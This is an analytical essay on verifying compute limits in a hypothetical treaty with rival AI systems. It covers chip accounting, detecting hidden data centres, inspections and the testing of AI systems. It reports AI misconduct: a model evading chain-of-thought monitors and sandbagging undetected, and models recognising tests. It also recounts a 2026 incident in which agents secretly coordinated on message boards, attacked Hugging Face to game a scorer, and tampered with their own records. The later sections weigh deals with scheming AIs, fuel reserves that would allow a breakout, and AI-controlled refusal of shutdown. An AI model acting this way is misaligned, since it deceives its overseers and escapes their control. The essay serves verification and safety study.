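A hidden data centre needs chips, and few companies can make them. The supply depends on TSMC, three producers of high-bandwidth memory, and ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip from the factory to the data centre that uses it. In principle, tracking works for one chip as well as for 100,000. They think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

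It does little about chips already sold. Researchers often count these in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their speed. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only about 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a government could do better. Still, sales records identify who bought a chip but can't establish where it is now.

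Smuggling to China gives some idea of how many chips can go missing even when a powerful government tries to prevent it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations cover almost 300,000, though courts have not tested most of the allegations.

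The biggest unknown is the amount of undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the 300,000 were 80% of the true figure, the total would be 375,000. If they were 10%, it would be 3 million, before any allowance for false allegations. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are fairly close to Epoch AI's. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

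Comparing records from different parties can expose gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. Neither gap shows where the missing equipment went or proves smuggling.

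Evidence from records also arrives late. Epoch AI published the Malaysian comparison in September 2026, more than eight months after the period it covers ended. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and warned that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

### A chip account

Inspectors could combine these records in an account like the one for plutonium:

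unexplained chips = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed or failed.

Suppose governments have agreed to count every AI chip in the world, and they count them much better than anyone can today. The table gives made-up results.

| Term | Chips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 20,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Declared and counted | 18,800,000 | 50,000 |
| Destroyed or failed | 900,000 | 90,000 |
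| Unexplained | 300,000 | 225,000 |

If the errors are independent, the standard error of the remainder is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 225,000. The true number of missing chips could then be anywhere from zero to about 740,000. A 1% error in the first term is twice the AI systems' declared stock.

Today's figures are much rougher. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It does not subtract retired chips, and it leaves out some manufacturers. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated its total by about a million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). That is more than the median estimate of all chips smuggled to China.

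The delay between sale and use adds another source of error. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, assuming a three-month delay. Chips that are missing from every data centre may therefore not have been installed yet.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and a 1% error in counting it would be 500,000 H100-equivalents.

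Suppose each unexplained chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half the peak speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would prohibit training runs above a fixed number of operations, from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the two most permissive. Working together, 300,000 chips would reach 10²⁷ operations in about 39 days, and 740,000 would take about 16. If the 300,000 chips stayed hidden, they could do as much computing each month as the five declared sites do in three months.

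This is a worst case, because much of the remainder would probably belong to human smugglers or to companies with poor records, and the chips would be scattered. Koopmanschap and Barten make a rougher version of this calculation for today's chips. They expect that further work could trace most of the chips without a known owner, leaving about a million, and they treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A chip account can therefore help estimate how large a hidden cluster might be, but inspectors need other evidence to find a particular building.

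### What a building gives away

A data centre sheds so much heat that its cooling equipment is often the best clue from outside. The descriptions in the table come mostly from Koopmanschap and Barten. The training times again assume 10¹⁵ operations per chip per second.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | What shows from outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |
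| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | A large power supply and extensive cooling | 3 hours | 4 months |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts but may occupy only 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious.

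Joshua Clymer built a program in 2025 that classifies satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise substations, regular rows of backup generators and clusters of cooling fans in satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. It concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings. Successive images can show a large site under construction, so inspectors may find it before anyone trains a model there. They would not help inspectors find a data centre in an existing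 warehouse if the owner changed only the inside.

Satellite images don't show the chips inside a data centre, so analysts infer its computing capacity from its power and cooling. To do this accurately, they need to know the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and other evidence to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 actual H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so an analyst who assumed that the building held H100s would have overestimated its computing capacity by about 60%. Scher and Thiergart also say that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents now could hold about 41,000 in three years without looking any different.

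Electricity records can reveal a load that stays steady day and night. A 10-megawatt load stands out to a utility, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants draw similar loads. A 100-chip site is harder to spot because millions of ordinary businesses each draw about as much power. A site could also stay out of utility records by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that some military ships have reactors with an electrical output in the low hundreds of megawatts.

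All these figures are for sites nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a seabed data center with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. It would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. At a depth of 35 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second would be enough to keep surface warming below about 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Underwater microphones might pick up the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships and wind farms produce the same hum.

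Construction would be easier to notice, because only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. Repairs would also be a problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Teague and colleagues conclude that someone with a data centre to hide would more likely put it underground or disguise it as an ordinary factory. That seems true of rival AI systems too, unless they had robots to do the repairs.

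### Insiders and inspections on suspicion

A spy, a whistleblower or a careless supplier could reveal a site that gives off no useful signal, such as a 100-chip container that no satellite could identify. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes "unclear" because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. They are also unsure how effective intelligence work would be, or interviews, in which accomplices may lie well. None of these methods has a measured detection rate for AI facilities.

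A hidden site is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 63%. With ten, it is about 10%, barely above the 9% needed for deterrence in the earlier example. Rewarding and protecting people who report could raise the 1%, but the timing of a report would still be unpredictable, as the Soviet biological programme showed.

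Someone then has to check the tip. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site because they suspect a violation. An inspector inside a building of any size can usually settle whether it contains AI chips, but deciding which buildings to visit causes delay. Suppose a satellite search covers 100,000 large buildings and wrongly flags 1% of them. Inspectors who visit 20 a week would need 50 weeks to see all 1,000. If the search also flagged one real site, they would reach it after about 25 weeks on average.

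If the site held 10,000 chips, that would be soon enough to stop a run of 10²⁷ operations, which would take three years. A run of 10²⁴ would have finished on the second day. Inspectors could narrow the search by starting with the flagged buildings that also had unusual electricity use or unexplained chip deliveries. But the time they have depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs, and that amount is falling.

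### What a compute limit does not measure

A limit on training compute restricts only one input to an AI system's capability. Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so reaching the same capability takes less computing each year.

Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite this figure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2025, Epoch AI put the rate higher, at about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. MIRI researchers that year estimated 16 to 60 times a year for "catch-up" progress, the fall in compute needed to match what another developer has already achieved.

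If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it falls by a factor of F in log F ÷ log r years. The first column below shows how long until a job that now needs 10,000 chips, enough for a satellite to detect, needs only 1,000. The second shows how long until a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations fits under a limit of 10²⁴.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10,000 chips to 1,000 | From 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴ |
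|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the limit would stay effective indefinitely, and at the top it would last about as long as in the last row. An agreement should not depend on any one of these numbers. The catch-up rate applies if a prohibited capability already exists and the AI systems want to copy it. Past rates came from a large research industry with plenty of chips for experiments, so a successful ban on research should slow progress. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and his colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

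A finished model can also do more if it gets more computing power when someone uses it, because it can reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best one. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts and a reliable test recognises a correct answer. With 22 independent attempts, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%, without any further training. A count of chips may understate this kind of growth. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

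Spreading training over distant sites makes it harder to check a computing limit by looking for large buildings. In low-bandwidth training, each site works on its own copy of the model for many steps and then exchanges a combined update with the others. A full update for a model with a trillion parameters might be 2 terabytes, which an ordinary gigabit connection can carry in about four and a half hours. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each, none of which would need a cooling tower, could then do roughly the work of one site with 10,000 chips, with some loss of efficiency.

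Spreading undeclared computing across several sites is risky for the cheater, because discovery of any one site could expose the rest. If each of ten sites independently had a 10% chance of discovery in a year, inspectors would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors should therefore count all the connected sites they find against a single limit.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft is the fullest attempt to deal with these problems in a treaty. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers can make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which used about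 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

The coalition could lower the limits as algorithms improved. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to one after two and a half years. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

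They therefore propose to restrict the research itself, banning work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited work. Governments would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because a new algorithm would be evidence of prohibited research.

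Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for this agreement and suggest building up to it in stages. They also accept that it would do little against an approach to AI that needed far fewer chips. Because the chips would still exist, a country that openly broke the agreement could move fast. Decommissioning the chips and the factories might make this take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

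The objection that the plan threatens liberty is at least as serious. The plan would put AI infrastructure under central control and have governments keep track of scientists because of what they know. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, and propose narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. They mainly reply that the present course is worse, because superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. That reply will persuade readers who think superintelligence is near, but those who doubt it will see the agreement as restricting research now to prevent a danger that may never arrive.

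The framework from Scher and colleagues mainly controls training, which is its most important limitation for an agreement with rival AI systems. They acknowledge that once an AI system can automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use finished models, which would require more invasive measures. In the running example, such systems already exist.

### When AI systems do the research

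If AI systems do the research, the checks on researchers become much less effective. The 63% chance that somebody talks was calculated for 100 people who decide independently. Ten thousand copies of one model might all make the same decision, so they might give inspectors little more chance of an informant than a single copy would. The people most likely to notice something would be outsiders, such as a broker who sold the chips or an electrician who wired the warehouse. They could reveal a hidden building but would know nothing about research inside a declared one.

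The check on approved methods carries over better because it examines the training run rather than the researcher, but it works only on runs that inspectors can see. A new algorithm usually needs testing, but the tests can be small. The 1% error in the annual account of the AI systems' chip-hours is about 8.8 million chip-hours, enough for roughly 3,000 training runs of 10²² operations, the size at which MIRI's monitoring begins. Once the AI systems had found a better method, it could fit in a short file, and no later inspection could remove it from every copy.

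Inspectors could reduce that margin by demanding a record of every job, or by allowing the AI systems fewer chips. When monitoring leaves too much doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors power off the hardware and, in the worst case, shut down the whole facility. A company could survive a shutdown, but for AI systems that run on the hardware, it is close to what they signed the agreement to avoid. Humans have also promised them electricity and undisturbed use of the five sites. The two sides would have to settle in advance how much doubt justifies switching off a hall, and what the AI systems would receive if the suspicion proved wrong.

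## Tests and incidents: AI systems as the inspected party

To settle terms like these, humans would need a counterpart that can sign for every system in the data halls and will still be the same party when the terms apply. Governments come close enough, because a treaty normally outlives the leaders who signed it and a country's borders show where it applies. A group of AI systems can copy, retrain and move itself, so an agreement with such a group would have to specify who is bound and where, which states can take for granted.

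### Who signs, and for whom

Suppose an AI system in hall 3 signs for the group. The signatory could be the single copy that took part in the talks, the model that thousands of copies share, or an organisation the copies have set up. A promise by one copy may lapse when its session ends. A promise by the model would cover copies that never saw the text and may act differently because their instructions and memories differ. An organisation most resembles a government, but humans would have to find out whether the copies obey it.

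A digital signature would not settle the question, because copying a system may also copy its key, and two copies that disagreed about the agreement could then both sign valid statements. The group could instead keep one key in sealed hardware at each of the five sites and require four signatures for any official statement, so that no single copy or intruder could speak for everyone. Voting is harder to arrange, because a faction could win by starting more copies of itself.

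An AI signatory can also change after it signs. Suppose the AI systems retrain their main model every month, and each new version has a 95% chance of honouring its predecessor's promises. The chance that all twelve versions in a year do so is 0.95¹², or 54%. The agreement could require the AI systems to declare the hash of every model they run. Whenever they declared a new hash, they would have to confirm the agreement and let inspectors repeat their tests.

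The running agreement avoids some of these problems by making the group responsible for everything that happens at its sites. But even a very large model fits on a few disks, so the group could hide copies elsewhere, which would make it harder to punish. In the earlier deterrence example, the group gained 10 if it cheated undetected and lost 100 if caught, so inspectors had to catch about 9% of attempts. If hidden copies cut the loss to 40, they would have to catch 20%.

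### What inspectors can learn from a copy

Inspectors could test a copy of an AI system in many simulated crises, which they can't do with a foreign leader. They would need the group to hand over its model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how the model behaves. The group might refuse, since a copy would also reveal how the group bargains. If it agreed, inspectors could use hashes and re-execution to confirm that their copy matched the model running in the data halls. They could then watch the copy's internal activity while it worked, or train it further to bring out abilities it had not shown.

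An experiment at Anthropic suggests that this access matters. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and rival AI systems might withhold their training data.

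Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tried to detect deception directly from a model's internal activity in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). When they set their detector to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests, but they still considered it too weak to rely on as a defence. At a million jobs a day, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The detector also learned from examples that people had already identified as deceptive, which inspectors may not have for a new model.

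### When the model recognises the test

Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tried to train models not to break rules covertly. They taught the models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that the situation looked like a test. In one experimental training run, the rate of such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers found that recognising a test made models break the rules less, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from better recognition of tests.

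To see how much this could distort a result, suppose a system breaks a rule in 10% of its real work but never in a test it recognises.

| Share of tests the system recognises | Violation rate the tests show |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% |
| 20.6% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The tests are still useful when the measured rate of test awareness is 20.6%, but at 99% a dangerous system would look almost as good as one that training had made safe. The true rate may be higher than the measured one, which includes only awareness that appears in the written reasoning.

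Rival AI systems would find it easier to tell that they are being tested than the models in this experiment did. A copy in the inspectors' hands is nearly always under test and could assume so from the start. Inspectors could reduce the problem by examining real work instead. If they pick a random job from last month and rerun it, the behaviour they examine took place before anyone picked the job. This covers only the situations that came up last month, so it can't show what the systems would do in a crisis or with an opportunity they have not yet had.

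Tests of ability have a related weakness. A system that designs a working chip has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may be holding back. A failed test is therefore poor evidence that the group is below a capability limit.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many AI models reason in a written text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers check this text for bad intentions. It is useful to inspectors because it may show why a system did something as well as what it did.

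GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model as of September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. The model's technical documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

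These results do not show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI reports separately on tests that encourage the model to evade monitors and tests that do not. The most worrying findings come mainly from the tests that encourage evasion. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in the chain of thought, and it considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier model. Better behaviour would explain that, but so would a monitor that caught two-thirds of the earlier model's serious misbehaviour and only one-third of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that do not depend on the chain of thought.

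The trend may continue for reasons unrelated to deception. Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass the model's internal results through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its calculation without writing anything down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found safety experts less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

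Readable reasoning can also be false. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper on AI agents designed to obey treaties, reviews experiments in which models gave plausible explanations that did not match how they had reached their answers. In other experiments, developers penalised models for writing down bad intentions, and the models learned to leave them out. An agreement that punished AI systems for what inspectors read in their reasoning could have the same effect. Inspectors might learn more by using the reasoning to decide where to look and penalising only actions.

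### The July 2026 incident

Much of the evidence about how AI agents behave as a group comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. Outsiders could reconstruct the break-in partly because the agents' reasoning was readable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest independent account. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and two of its staff worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research.

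OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents noticed traces of each other in a software service they all used, and one turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the rest. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

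OpenAI staff twice noticed agents using message boards before the attack on Hugging Face, according to the company's own technical report. An internal team saw agents using an earlier board around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using such a board but advised that the exercise could continue. After the service failed in early July, OpenAI took it offline, made changes and resumed the exercises on 7 July. Agents set up a new board the next day and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack a day later.

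Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. In arms-control terms, the monitoring worked better than the verification, because sensors and staff had collected evidence of the message board but the leaders responsible for responding did not understand what it meant. About three days passed between the new board's first message and an attack by hundreds of agents, so an inspector who reviewed the records weekly could have learned of the attack only after it was over.

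The incident is strong evidence that systems designed to be isolated may not be. Any service that two halls share, even one they need for permitted work, could become a channel between them. If systems in different halls agreed on a story through such a channel, questioning all of them might reveal little more than questioning one.

Agents may also behave alike without much persuasion. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% quickly joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their tasks. This fits the worry that copies of one model would provide few informants. However, the evidence covers only two models in one exercise, and OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations.

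Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, and all of the tampering it found was small and easy to recognise as testing. The reasoning METR read was about fooling the automatic scorer, not human investigators. METR could not rule out more skilful tampering that left no trace. For a data-centre agreement, the safest lesson is to record an AI system's actions on equipment that the system cannot reach.

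METR's method for checking completeness would be useful to inspectors too. The investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the agents' records for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their sample produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. They also found that many records were missing small pieces. The comparison worked because the board and the agents' records were separate sources. It could not reveal messages sent elsewhere, and METR found that agents had used a few other channels.

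METR's access depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR first received about 285 selected records, and OpenAI supplied a much fuller set after METR pointed out the gaps. The later records substantially changed METR's understanding. METR praised OpenAI's openness, but an inspected party with something to hide could have withheld those records. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. Those are among the questions it wants independent investigators to answer after such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

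OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but the agents had not breached a bargain. They had received instructions, and nobody had negotiated terms with them or offered them anything for staying within the limits. The incident shows that AI agents can find each other, organise and interfere with records. It provides little evidence about whether AI systems would keep an agreement they had signed and benefited from.

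### Offers to AI models

A few researchers have tested whether models respond to offers. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus, a model that sometimes misled its developers when they asked it to do things it objected to. They gave it a chance to object openly instead. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that the model took the deal over 75% of the time and that the researchers paid the $4,000.

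Offering money made no more difference than promising that Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, would hear the objection. The model may have valued being heard, or it may have taken the offer as a sign that objecting was acceptable. The experiment shows that an offer can change what a model discloses, but not that a model would give up power for payment or keep a promise for years.

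Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris (2025) proposed larger bargains in *Making deals with early schemers*. Their "schemers" are AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but are still too weak to be confident of taking control. Such a system might accept a share of future resources in return for admitting its goals or doing honest safety research. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research has made similar proposals. They think a central obstacle is the difficulty of making promises that an AI system can believe.

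Humans can check evidence of sabotage before they pay for it, but honest research is harder to judge because a subtle flaw might stay hidden for years. A promise not to seize power is even harder to verify, since a system could reveal one hidden advantage and keep another secret. The limit on self-improvement in the running example resembles that promise.

Paying AI systems to confess to scheming can also encourage them to scheme. If humans paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a system could scheme, save the evidence and sell it, as Transformer points out. Humans could limit this by paying only for violations committed before a fixed date. An agreement with rival AI systems could apply the same cutoff to an opening amnesty, in which the systems declare their old secret projects without penalty.

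### How AI systems could check human promises

An AI system that receives an offer has to judge whether the offer is real. Humans may control everything the system reads, and they can train it to hold false beliefs. Developers also stage fictional situations to see how models behave. Suppose a real offer is worth 100 to the system, a test is worth nothing, and accepting requires admitting to hidden goals, which loses the system 5 either way. If 99 of every 100 offers are tests, an offer is worth 1 on average, so the system should refuse. Accepting makes sense only if at least one offer in 20 is real.

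Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed formal honesty policies, described in Transformer. A developer would mark genuine offers with an "honest" tag, never use the tag in a test, and compensate models it had deceived in safety research. The tag would make some tests harder to run, because a model could suspect that any untagged message might be false. A digital signature could stop others from forging the tag, but it would not stop the developer from lying. If the developer gave a model the wrong public key, the model would accept forged tags as genuine.

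A system might instead estimate the resources humans would need to fake the evidence. If faking it would take more than keeping the promise, the promise is probably real. The simplest evidence is an immediate payment that nobody can take back. Money in a bank account is weaker evidence, because AI systems have no legal right to own it and a court or government could seize it. Human trustees could hold the money for them, but the AI systems would then have to trust the trustees.

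Rival AI systems with their own data centres would be better placed to verify an agreement than a model in a developer's laboratory. They could measure the electricity they received, count the replacement chips and compare news from many independent sources. They would have more trouble confirming that humans were not planning an attack. This is the completeness problem in reverse, since no number of honest statements about declared military plans would rule out a secret one. They could not examine a president's intentions as humans might examine a model's weights, and a new government could abandon the president's policy. A company would be an even weaker counterpart because it has no authority to promise what its government will do.

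Humans could make the promise of electricity more believable by letting the AI systems store fuel at their sites, so that a sudden cut would not switch them off at once. But the reserve would also let a cheating system keep computing after humans cut the power. With 90 days of fuel, the 100,000 declared chips could perform almost 8 × 10²⁶ operations at 10¹⁵ useful operations per chip per second, close to the most permissive training limits in the proposals. Ten days of fuel would allow about 9 × 10²⁵. Each extra day would protect the AI systems better against betrayal but leave humans less able to stop a breakout.

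### Whose AI analyses the data?

Inspectors monitoring a million jobs a day could not read them all, so they would need AI to find the suspicious ones. METR's investigation shows why this help is useful and why it is risky. Many of the agents' records ran to millions of tokens, and METR says people could not have analysed them in the time available. It used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly to run agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

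The analysts made ordinary mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an analyst described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to review the case, and it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

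METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have detected them. Reading about agents that worked together to break the rules might have encouraged the analysts to do the same. A human inspectorate would be unlikely to let a suspect's close relative review the evidence. If humans trained the analysts to distrust rival AI systems, those systems would worry that the analysts were biased against them.

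Using several models from different developers would help, as long as their mistakes were independent. But models trained on much of the same text may share blind spots.

Inspectors could also insert known violations into the records. If an analyst found all 60, its miss rate would be below 5% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This assumes that the analyst cannot tell planted cases from real ones, but some models can recognise tests.

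False accusations are easier to catch than omissions. Human inspectors can require an AI analyst that reports a violation to point to the exact record, which they can then read, but an analyst protecting a cheater only has to stay silent. Inspectors should therefore spend part of their time checking a random sample of the records the AI has cleared, though this would catch a careless analyst sooner than one that concealed a single important job.

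### AI agents that follow the treaty

Another approach would be to build the AI systems so that they refuse to break the agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes this for agents that work for governments. Such an agent would follow its government's instructions except where they violated a particular treaty. The paper treats the agent as a tool of the state, with no legal duties of its own, so the idea has to be adapted somewhat when AI systems are themselves a party.

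In the simplest version, the agent checks each plan before acting. It identifies the parts of the treaty that might apply and considers how to interpret them. If the text is unclear, it consults other legal sources or rulings from an agreed tribunal. It then estimates the chance that the plan would violate the treaty. If that chance is above a limit set in advance, it refuses and looks for another plan.

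This could help with the limit on self-improvement, because an agent might recognise prohibited research that no sensor could identify, and stop doing it. Current models have some of the necessary legal skill. In a 2025 international law competition, judges who did not know that AI had written certain submissions gave them average to superior scores, though they found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity.

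An AI system that is skilled at interpreting treaties may still not interpret them honestly. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law but had not used that method themselves. Training can also teach models to tell users what they want to hear, so an agent might settle on a strained reading of a treaty that permitted whatever its government wanted. Rival AI systems would have an even stronger reason to do this, because they would be interpreting limits on their own power.

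The paper suggests that the parties could test agents until both sides accepted their judgements, even if nobody could confirm how the agents had reached them. People judge human judges partly by their consistency, but inspectors can repeat a test on an AI system far more often, and the system may learn to recognise the test. Each side would also need proof that the model in use was the one it had tested, with the same instructions and treaty text. The group could declare a hash of the model, instructions and treaty text, and inspectors could rerun a random sample of jobs to check whether the declared version had produced the original results.

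These checks would miss an undeclared model, such as an unrestricted agent running in a warehouse. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a similar problem with governments, which could give a prohibited task to an agent in a department that the treaty did not cover. AI systems that control their own training could also remove their treaty-following restriction later, though a changed hash would reveal this at declared sites. Treaty-following design would reduce the need to read every job, but inspectors would still have to monitor the declared data centres and search for undeclared ones.

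Humans could accept similar restrictions in return. For example, treaty-following agents could manage the electricity supply to the five sites and refuse any shutoff order the agreement did not allow. The AI systems could examine those agents more thoroughly than they could examine a government. This would make the human promise more believable, but only by making an emergency shutdown harder, and humans might need one if the inspectors had missed something.
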